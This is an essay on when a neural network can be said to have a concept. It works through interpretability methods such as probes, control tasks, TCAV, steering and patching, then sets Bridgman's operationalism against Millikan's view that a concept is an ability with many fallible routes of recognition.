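# When does a neural network have a concept? Many routes of recognition as evidence

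## What it means to say that a neural network has a concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the strength of the connections between those units, and nobody specifies in advance what the network will learn. Researchers often say that a trained network "has the concept" of a bridge, a lemon or a lie. This claim of concept possession means, roughly, that the network has some state or ability that lets it think of that thing, or keep track of it, beyond handling the word for it. Scientists have long asked whether animals, infants and people with brain injuries have particular concepts, as *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out, and they still disagree about what would count as an answer.

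*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air friction, which affects real measurements, and on one assessment LOOK-UP is right for 83% of inputs and EQUATION for 76%. Two scientists accept all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. "Dr Benchmark" picks LOOK-UP, arguing that understanding is at least partly a matter of performance. "Dr Decode" picks EQUATION, arguing that its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about, which the table holds at best implicitly.

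More data, including another run of the assessment, would not help Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode until they have an account of understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well is all or part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks the score is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

Someone who cares about performance need not favour the table. Suppose we ask both systems about 1.5 seconds, a time for which LOOK-UP has no entry. EQUATION returns about 11 metres and LOOK-UP fails. Someone who thinks understanding is just an ability can therefore prefer EQUATION too, provided that the ability covers new cases. Chen and colleagues call views of that kind ability-based. They call views like Dr Decode's, on which understanding means having the right representations or algorithms inside, model-based. Both kinds of view can favour EQUATION, for different reasons,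 but they can disagree about other cases. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person regularly misapplies it. Many people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, which is a problem for a purely internal account.

Inferring understanding from evidence requires more care with machines than with people. A law graduate's bar-exam score is good evidence of legal understanding partly because graduates who score well usually also have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored in the top 10% without having practised law, and its score may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in humans.

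### The concept, the word and the internal state

Understanding gravity takes more than having the concept of a lemon. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three tiers of understanding: having concepts, grasping facts about the world, and grasping the principles that unify those facts. But even at the lowest tier, as at the higher ones, we have to distinguish what having a concept consists in from what is evidence of having one.

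A model that accepts both text and images can receive lemons as input in several forms, including the English word "lemon", a description ("the sour yellow fruit that people squeeze over fish"), a photograph, and the French word *citron*. We can ask whether such a model has the concept LEMON, where the capitals follow a philosophers' convention for naming a concept as opposed to a word. The convention is useful because words and concepts don't match one to one. "Lemon" and *citron* are two words for the same concept, and in English "lemon" can also express a second concept, a car that keeps breaking down. A model that produced the word "lemon" in all the usual places but didn't distinguish the fruit from the car would have a poor claim to the concept, despite its good command of the word.

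A concept also differs slightly from a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the philosophical definition of a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Machine-learning engineers often use the term for any pattern of numbers in the middle of a network, whether or not it has such a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends the engineers' usage as productive for describing, comparing and manipulating networks, but argues that anyone who moves from that usage to the philosophical one must explain how a state comes to be about one thing and not another.

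Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a single unit or a pattern across thousands of them, and the content might be lemons. A researcher who finds a state that becomes active whenever a lemon appears has a candidate vehicle but still knows very little about its content, since the same state might be about yellow ovals, sour things, or passages in which the word "lemon" is likely to come next.

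There is no agreed way to decide between those candidates. One answer appeals to history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On a historical view, that label is about strawberries because the training pictures in the class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Another answer, reported by Beckmann and Queloz, appeals to causal role. It holds that a state represents a thing only if the state helps to cause the model's behaviour regarding that thing, and only if the model uses the state in a way that explains the model's success. A state that merely correlates with the thing would fail this condition. Such correlations are easy to produce, because a model that compresses text efficiently must end up with states that correlate with whatever gave rise to the text.

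The word "feature", common in research on the insides of networks, tends to hide the difference between vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for AI researchers, gives examples from an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. In one passage features "are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but elsewhere they are things in the picture, such as dogs' heads. Later definitions still differ. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that the model encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal mechanisms of networks), defines it as a geometric structure inside the model that predicts the presence of a concept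 and matters causally to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things called features, and attributes this variety to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

In the more convenient, internal sense, a feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to some aspect of the input. Such a feature may carry a concept, but finding one falls short of finding the concept, because the model might keep track of lemons through several features or through something no one has yet isolated. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about refusal. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

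### How researchers look inside

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with no labels for what they represent. A list of *d* numbers specifies a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Under this hypothesis, the further the point lies along the lemon direction, the more strongly the network represents the input as involving lemons. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

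A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property of the input from the model's activations. To detect lemons, they run the model on many inputs, label which ones involve lemons, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. In the simplest case, the probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned numbers, and a high score means "lemon". High accuracy is evidence that information about lemons is present and extractable. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may have learned a correlate such as yellowness. One standard check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original accuracy is weak evidence of what the activations encode.

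Sparse autoencoders dispense with the labels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations out of a much larger stock of features, under a penalty that keeps most of them at or near zero for any one input. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z lists the strengths of the features, D turns them back into activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a given feature most strongly and give it a name. The name is an interpretation, and the features themselves depend in part on the researchers' choices. With different settings, one feature may split into several finer ones, and Williams and colleagues note that the field has no principled basis for choosing between the resulting decompositions. They doubt that there must be a single correct one.

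Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher adds a direction v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h, giving h + αv. A common way to find v is to take the average activations on inputs with lemons and subtract the average on inputs without them. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers at Anthropic forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. A result like this is evidence that the direction influences the output. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because such a large change may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

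Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a sentence about a lemon and records the activations at one layer and word position. She then runs it on a matching sentence about a plum, substitutes the recorded activations at the same place, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the model now continues as though the fruit were sour, the copied state carried information that later layers use, and the size of the change in the output measures the effect. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often carry the same information along several pathways, and an untouched pathway may have preserved the original answer.

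### Agreement between routes and agreement between methods

Probes, autoencoders, steering, patching and asking the model questions about lemons are all methods that investigators use. The word, the description, the photograph and *citron* are routes by which the model itself can recognize a lemon. Methods and routes are easy to confuse because "the evidence agrees" can mean that the methods agree or that the routes do, and these support different conclusions.

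Suppose a probe, an autoencoder feature and a steering experiment all pick out the same direction for lemons, but the researcher used only English sentences. This agreement between methods is decent evidence about how the model handles English text on lemons, but no evidence about how it handles photographs. Now suppose another researcher uses only a probe, trained on the English word, and it also picks out photographs of lemons and French recipes that call for *citron* without further training. Here the routes agree, but the evidence comes from a single method. If the probe in fact responds to citrus fruit in general, the routes agree about the wrong thing, and adding more routes might not expose the mistake. The researcher would have to test the probe on other citrus fruits, such as limes and oranges.

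Different methods don't always provide independent evidence. For example, researchers can use a probe's learned weights as the direction for steering. If the steering succeeds, it adds evidence that the direction has effects, but it doesn't count as an independent discovery of the direction.

### One definition and four positions

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" and require that it "can be identified across different instances or contexts". If that is right, then identifying LEMON in both a photograph and a sentence helps determine whether the network has a concept at all, rather than being only a symptom of one. The definition allows concepts that only a machine has and that no human language can describe. It does not specify whether the model or the researcher does the identifying. Because the survey separates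 the meaning of the unit from the process of recognising it, it also leaves open how many routes of recognition a model needs and how often a route may fail.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete latent variable, a hidden factor that humans can interpret and that helped produce the text, such as tense, sentiment or topic. Under this definition, concepts are part of the process that generated the text, and how well a model's activations recover them is a separate question. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, replying to commentators in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term that allows many definitions. A demanding definition might require working memory, goal-directed attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, while a looser one might require only the ability to combine ideas for any purpose and so include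 many more systems.

Some disputes over whether a model has LEMON are therefore about what a word means, and the parties could end them by saying which definition they have in mind. But two people who agree that having LEMON means being able to keep track of lemons can still disagree about what that ability requires and what would reveal it. There are four main positions on this. The first is that there is a defining test, whose result would by itself settle whether a system has the concept. The second, held by Ruth Millikan, is that a concept is an ability to same-track, which means treating encounters with the same thing as encounters with the same thing however differently it appears, and that this ability has many fallible routes and no defining one. The third draws on Tyler Burge and takes perceptual constancy as the mark of genuine representation. A system has perceptual constancy when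 it perceives a property such as colour or shape as the same while the stimulation of its senses changes. The fourth treats use as more important than recognition, so a system that could spot a lemon by every available route would still lack LEMON if it could do nothing further, such as infer that the juice will sting in a cut.

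## The view that a single test can settle it

The idea of a defining test is much older than neural networks. It follows from the classical theory of concepts, which holds that a concept consists of simpler concepts that together define it. For example, BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, so something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. Each condition is individually necessary, and the conditions are jointly sufficient (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) treats every other account of how concepts are structured as a development of the classical theory or a reaction to it.

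*Classical Theory of Concepts*, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's entry in the Encyclopedia of the Mind, separates the claim that concepts have definitions from the claim that anyone who has a concept knows its definition. People often confuse the two. His example defines a lemon as a pale yellow, tart, oval citrus fruit. If both claims are true, we can test whether a system has the concept LEMON by checking that it accepts fruits that meet all of these conditions and rejects fruits that fail one.

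Margolis and Laurence explain that much of the theory's appeal comes from using the same few components to explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it, and what it applies to. On this theory, a child learns LEMON by combining PALE YELLOW, TART, OVAL and CITRUS. She sorts fruit by checking each component in turn, and the concept applies to whatever fits them all. If concepts worked this way, a sorting test would directly examine what it is to have the concept.

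Philosophers have produced few satisfactory definitions. Some lemons are not yellow, tart or oval, but they are still lemons because they have the right genetic structure and lineage. A fruit could also have all three features and not be a lemon, because its inner nature is wrong. A system that perfectly applied a definition based on these features would therefore misclassify some lemons. People can also have a concept while believing a false definition of it, such as one that says dolphins are fish. Scientists can abandon even an explicit definition. Physicists defined momentum as mass times velocity and later found that momentum is conserved. When special relativity brought the definition and the conservation law into conflict, they gave up the definition and kept the law.

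### One operation, one concept

Replacing the verbal definition with a procedure avoids some of this trouble. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On his view, if we find the length of a house by laying a rod against it repeatedly and counting, then "length" means only that procedure, specified in enough detail. He insisted that the set of operations be unique, since otherwise the concept would be ambiguous. We have to measure the distance to the moon by a different procedure, timing a beam of light, so strictly that distance is a different concept and should have a different name.

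This doctrine, operationalism, came out of Percy Bridgman's laboratory work. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the known gauges broke down at those pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this problem with his worry about concepts that no method of measurement supports.

Under operationalism, we would choose one procedure for testing whether a neural network has the concept LEMON, such as running a particular probe on a particular set of photographs, and take its result as the answer. A probe trained on sentences would measure a different concept. This approach has advantages, although treating these as separate concepts sounds extravagant. Two researchers who follow the procedure correctly will reach the same verdict without first agreeing on a theory of meaning. They also avoid having to weigh mixed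 evidence. Suppose a model names lemons in photographs and translates *citron* correctly but fails on descriptions. Anyone who treats all three results as evidence has to decide how much each counts, and it is hard to see how they would choose the weights.

The other advantage is protection against lumping different things together. Before Einstein, physicists used one notion of simultaneity for events in the same place and for events far apart, although judging distant events takes a further operation. They wrongly assumed that whether two events were simultaneous could not depend on the observer's motion. Bridgman thought that attention to operations would have kept physicists open to this discovery. A researcher who keeps LEMON-in-photographs apart from LEMON-in-text similarly avoids assuming that the model treats them as one thing. Bridgman did let physicists use a single name when two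 operations gave the same numbers wherever both applied, but he regarded this as a practical convenience, not as proof that both operations measured the same thing.

If a concept is nothing apart from the operations, *Operationism again* objects, then the operations have nothing to converge on. Their agreement would mean no more than the coincidence that someone's temperature and waist measurement are both 37. A model's success with both the photograph and the word could therefore never be evidence of a single concept behind them. Carl Hempel also complained that concepts would multiply without end. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a measurement defines a concept, it is automatically valid, so we cannot sensibly ask whether it is. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

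### Detecting a concept in a network

Machine-learning researchers rarely defend operationalism, but some of their working rules resemble it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes network dissection, which compares the region of an image that activates a unit with the region that a human has labelled, say, "head". The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the unit counts as representing the concept. Lee and colleagues also describe how to "identify the existence" of a concept in a layer by training a classifier on the layer's activations.

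Rules like these are easier to accept if having a concept does not take much. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, offers an account of concept possession that he calls undemanding. It associates concepts with abilities and requires neither mental states nor consciousness. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. Networks show that they possess an extension "through activation patterns in their hidden or output layers". Possessing the meaning "encompasses the representation of some inferential relations", for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. He considers both extension and meaning relevant, but does not say how many inferential relations are enough.

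One of the methods he examines is the concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept the researcher chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image classifiers. To build a vector for stripes, a researcher collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations f(x) that each photograph x produces at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped side.

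So far this is a probe with two classes. The scoring adds a question about the network's output, namely whether a move in the striped direction makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra". Let h be the raw score that the network gives to "zebra", computed from the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of the score for a picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

which is the rate at which h rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v. The final score, called TCAV, is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If the move raised h for 80 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score would be 0.8, however small the rises were.

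Any two sets of photographs will yield a vector, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random photographs and keep a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known image classifier, this check rejected a spurious finding that dots mattered for zebras. They also use the accuracy of the linear classifiers to estimate where in the network each concept is learned. Accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects rose in the later ones. In making these estimates, they treat a linear classifier's success at detecting a concept as evidence that the network has learned it.

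Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks for which they had another way to measure what each network relied on. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the set with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers used its accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score for the picture rose as the proportion of wrong captions increased. This is good evidence that the score can measure what a network relies on. But it supports TCAV as an instrument, not as a definition, because the experimenters needed an independent standard to check it against.

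Identifying which concept the vector stands for is harder. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a set of examples in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. The resulting vector might stand for ORANGE rather than BASKETBALL. Something similar may have happened in one of Kim and colleagues' demonstrations. They ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the vector reflected its concept, but a vector for business suits would also have ranked pinstripes highest.

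Räz thinks this difficulty affects all such methods, because a limited set of instances never fixes a meaning. He suggests that where we see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He proposes combining methods that have different weaknesses and trusting what they agree on. So although he requires little for a network to have a concept, he does not believe any single existing test can establish that it has one.

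### What a probe's success shows

Even if the researcher chooses her examples perfectly, the probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, using the network's activations as little more than input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can get such tags right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

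A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech but 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes would seem to be equally good evidence about ELMo if judged only by their accuracy on real parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with a baseline that passes ELMo's vectors for single words through a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from context.

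| What the probe reads | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Small-network probe: accuracy | Small-network probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

If 96% accuracy were enough to show that a network has the concept of parts of speech, the untrained baseline would qualify too. With the small-network probe, the baseline is more accurate than ELMo's second layer, but the second layer has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the baseline and the first layer, so a probe can rely on each word's usual tag. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their material and their skill.

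Even a selective probe may find information that the network never uses. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports language models in which a probe can tell from the internal states which of two events causes the other, although the models' own yes-or-no answers do not express it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable, and cites a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of several languages more accurately than comparable linear ones.

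### Probing practice since the control task

Control tasks also drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that such a task may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language, so that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. In a control task, for example, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the same study suggested the opposite.

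Researchers still use the idea. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the standard correction to raw accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method for building its control task. Others have adapted the control to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written-out reasoning, will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by using only a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect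 score is 1.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three standard checks for probes that are supposed to detect more than vocabulary. A researcher studying moral judgement might hold out every example containing "betray" from training and then test the probe on those examples. She might also paraphrase the test sentences, or write sentences in which a surface cue such as length no longer predicts the moral label. Caution is warranted even when a probe's label seems apt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that feed into probes for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness in a small Llama model, and found features for place names and common function words alongside more specific ones.

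This checking is hard to reconcile with the view that a probe's result defines the concept. Gillies argues that if a measurement defines a concept, we can't ask whether the measurement is valid, yet these researchers keep asking exactly that. They evidently take "the network represents parts of speech" to mean more than "this probe scores 97%". They added each control because they judged that the previous test had given a wrong or doubtful answer, which they could not have learned from that test alone. The view has trouble accounting for this even if a defender combines the probe and its controls into one larger test with a fixed pass mark.

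### Freiesleben's three assumptions

A test can also give the wrong answer because researchers look for the concept in the wrong place. Freiesleben divides the popular view that networks acquire human concepts into three assumptions and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The least controversial claim is that neural networks work well. Freiesleben finds the theoretical support for this weak but the empirical evidence strong, at least when the kind of data doesn't change. Exceptions include a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

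Freiesleben finds mixed evidence for the assumption that networks learn human concepts. Engineers can reuse parts of a network trained on one task for another, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned only quirks of its original data. TCAV results suggest that some of what networks learn is familiar to us, such as the redness of fire engines. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, including textures that reliably predict a class but people do not use.

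Freiesleben is most sceptical of the assumption that single units represent concepts. In the original work on network dissection, the best examples shown had an overlap of about 30% with the human-labelled region, and a unit needed only 4% to count as representing a concept. Freiesleben finds no explanation for that threshold, so the test still relies on the kind of judgement it was supposed to avoid. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit in the network that its investigators considered most interpretable, while 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on a class by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is a risky guess, because the units might compensate for one another when only a few are missing.

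His distinctions matter when choosing a defining test. A network could have LEMON spread over thousands of units, and a test of single units would miss it. A concept activation vector can detect a pattern across a whole layer, so it avoids that mistake.

### A better test

The defender can accept these criticisms and reply that the failure of some tests does not rule out a good one. Probe accuracy and network dissection both measure correlation, so perhaps the defining test should be causal. Freiesleben's own criterion could serve as one. He proposes that a part of a model represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He ends by challenging researchers to show him a network whose units meet both conditions, and says this would convince him. For LEMON, a researcher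 would look for a part that responds to lemons, remove it, and check whether the model stops recognizing lemons but still recognizes limes.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carried a linguistic property, removed that direction, and measured the change in the model's performance. A test like this can expose information that the model never uses, but a negative result is harder to interpret because, as with activation patching, a second copy of the information may preserve the model's behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", where ablation means removing part of a network's internal state.

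The defender can also avoid Gillies's objection by no longer claiming that the test defines the concept. A genetic test can settle whether a fruit is a lemon, although nobody defined "lemon" by its genes. Botanists could rely on such a test once they knew what lemons have in common. Perhaps having LEMON likewise consists of having one kind of internal state, which researchers will eventually learn to detect. We could then ask whether their test was valid, and it might be. But this defence assumes that the many things a system can do with lemons, from naming them in photographs to translating *citron*, depend on a single state inside it.

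## The view that a concept is an ability with many fallible routes

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that the concept LEMON is an ability to keep track of lemons, and that no single way of recognising or describing them defines it. She reaches this view in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) by asking what a learner needs concepts for.

Millikan begins with the things that concepts are of, which she calls "substances", a term borrowed from Aristotle. They include stuffs such as milk, kinds such as cats, and individuals such as one's mother. Some of what we learn about a substance on one encounter still holds on the next. If we learn that ice is slippery, that cats eat fish and that a man called Xavier knows Greek, we can usually rely on this later. Other findings may not hold, since the next cat may be striped although this one was black, and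 Xavier may be asleep instead of talking. Red squares are not a substance, because studying one teaches us nothing about the next beyond what is true of red things and of square things separately.

The category of substances has vague edges. Millikan first said there was nothing to learn about white things. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, her reply to commentators on the article, she accepted the correction that white things get dirty easily, and added that they stay cool in sunlight. Some substances are better than others because they support more predictions or more reliable ones.

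What we learn has to carry over to new cases for a reason, not by coincidence, but the reason varies. Samples of gold share an inner structure, chairs resemble one another partly because human bodies do, and animals of one species are alike largely because their genes are copies. A learner need not know the reason. A child who has learned that lemons are sour can rely on this without having heard of genes. For Millikan, this is why a concept need not contain a definition or theory of its object. One must already be able to think about lemons to have a theory about them.

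### Recognising the same thing again

Most of a thing's properties are not apparent at any given moment. We have to taste a lemon to find out that it is sour, and disturb a cat to find out that it scratches. It therefore helps to have learned these properties earlier, but a learner can use what she remembers about lemons only if she recognises that this is a lemon. She has to recognise it from the properties that are apparent now, which may differ from the ones she met before. So anyone who uses knowledge of substances needs to be able to reidentify them under a wide variety of conditions, an ability that Millikan later calls same-tracking.

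Suppose you have learned that yogurt is edible and, at another time, that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. In Millikan's caricature, you might have stored one fact under a mental heart symbol and the other under a mental diamond symbol. If you don't realise that both symbols stand for the same food, you can't combine the two facts to work out that there is something to eat in the refrigerator.

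Nobody has an ideal ability to recognise lemons, one that works under all conditions and never makes a mistake. Someone who refuses ever to be wrong will hardly ever recognise anything, so it is better to use many signs that are each fairly reliable. We recognise family members by their voices, footsteps, handwriting and clothes, and by how they look from dozens of angles. Each of these signs can fail, and in some conditions you would walk past your own husband or mistake a stranger for him. Millikan adds that none of these signs defines him, alone or in combination. He would still be your husband if his voice changed and he forgot how to write.

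Anything we know about a thing can help us identify it. We think "that can't be Sally, because Sally doesn't know French", or "that can't be real gold, because real gold would cost more". Millikan suspects that this is why people confuse having a concept of something with knowing properties that would identify it.

She also distinguishes reidentifying from classifying. A librarian classifying a book has its whole contents in front of her, and psychologists who study how people sort things usually make all the relevant properties visible. A shopper who recognises a lemon by its skin has only part of the evidence, and uses it to apply what she already knows about the properties she can't see. On this view, the sorting test suggested by the classical theory would test a different skill from the one that matters.

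Recognition is not quite enough for a concept, because the learner also needs some idea of what she could find out about the thing. For example, we can ask how tall Mama is and at what temperature gold melts, but not how tall gold is or at what temperature chairs melt.

Words are another route to recognizing a thing. Millikan points out that we can recognize rain by how it looks through a window, by how it sounds on a roof, or by hearing someone say "Hey, guys, it's raining!" She thinks that believing what we are told is much more like perceiving than philosophers have supposed, although it is more fallible. Many people who could not pick out a piece of molybdenum have a concept of it entirely through language. If this is right, a lack of eyes does not by itself prevent a system from having the concept LEMON. But the system would have to keep track of lemons through words, which takes more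 than matching strings of letters, because the same word can refer to different things. When two people are called John, for example, we usually rely on context to work out which one the speaker means.

### Why mistakes do not redefine a concept

Two-year-olds often call lions and tigers "kitty". The linguist George Lakoff took this as a sign that they have a different category from adults. Millikan asks how he knows they don't believe that lions are kitties grown big. If they do, they are thinking of cats and are wrong about which animals are cats. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard, and she insisted that he was "Uncle Albert". It does not follow that "Uncle Albert", as she used it, also referred to her father. Millikan compares these children to a child who has half learned to ride a bicycle, which is not the same as having perfectly mastered some other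 activity.

Millikan calls the opposing view descriptionism, though she later regretted the name. On that view, a thinker's methods of applying a concept determine its extension, so whatever they are disposed to call a lemon falls under their concept. Millikan instead separates a person's concept from their conception, which consists of the ways they know of identifying the thing and their expectations about which of its properties will stay the same. Two people can have conceptions with nothing in common and still have concepts of the same substance. By the same reasoning, a model that learned about lemons only from photographs and a model that learned about them only from text could both have the concept LEMON.

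The bicycle comparison shows how the children could be making mistakes, but it does not prove that they are. To call something a failed attempt at recognising cats, we need an independent reason to say that cats were the target. Millikan's theory of function, discussed below, gives her such a reason. She also argues, in *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas*, that knowing how to do something comes in degrees, and that repeated misidentification can make it less clear what a thought is about. A girl who mistakes her father for Uncle Albert once has made an error, but if she kept storing facts about both men in one place, it would become less and less clear which of them she was thinking of.

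### Agreement without a theory

If the world determines what a concept refers to, nobody can tell by reflection alone whether their concept refers to anything. For example, people once described temperaments as "bilious", but no real property matched the word. Critics object that, on this view, we can't know what we are thinking about, or whether we are thinking about anything at all. In the lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan agrees that reflection can't settle this and sets out to explain how experience can.

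She holds that knowing what one is thinking of means being able to recognise when one is thinking of it again. People use this ability in inference. Someone who believes that Bill is older than Sam, and that Sam is older than Tom, can conclude that Tom is younger than Bill. To do so, they treat two thoughts of Sam as thoughts of the same person. They don't need any opinion about their own thoughts to do this, but they have made a mistake if those thoughts are about two different Sams.

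Millikan explains how we test this ability by drawing on Carl Hempel, who also criticised Bridgman's operationalism. Geologists assume that if quartz is harder than calcite and calcite is harder than gypsum, quartz is harder than gypsum. They also assume that the harder of two minerals is the one that scratches the other. Together these assumptions imply that if quartz scratches calcite and calcite scratches gypsum, quartz scratches gypsum, which we can check on actual rocks. Hempel inferred that neither assumption is more of a definition, or more of a factual claim, than the other. Similarly, we can measure temperature with a column of mercury, a volume of gas or a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. Bridgman's strict doctrine would count these as three concepts of temperature. On Hempel's view they are three ways of determining one property, none of which defines it.

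Hempel and Quine concluded from such cases that experience tests only whole theories. Millikan accepts that there are many operations but rejects this conclusion. She argues that if every known method gives 40 degrees for the same bath of water, the agreement is evidence that being at 40 degrees is a real property, even for someone who knows no laws about temperature. The only theory being tested is what she calls a "mini-theory", that if p then p. If the water is at 40 degrees according to one method, it should be at 40 degrees according to the others. This can fail, even though it looks trivial, because two thermometers in the same bath may disagree. The agreement is stronger evidence when it was less likely to come about by coincidence.

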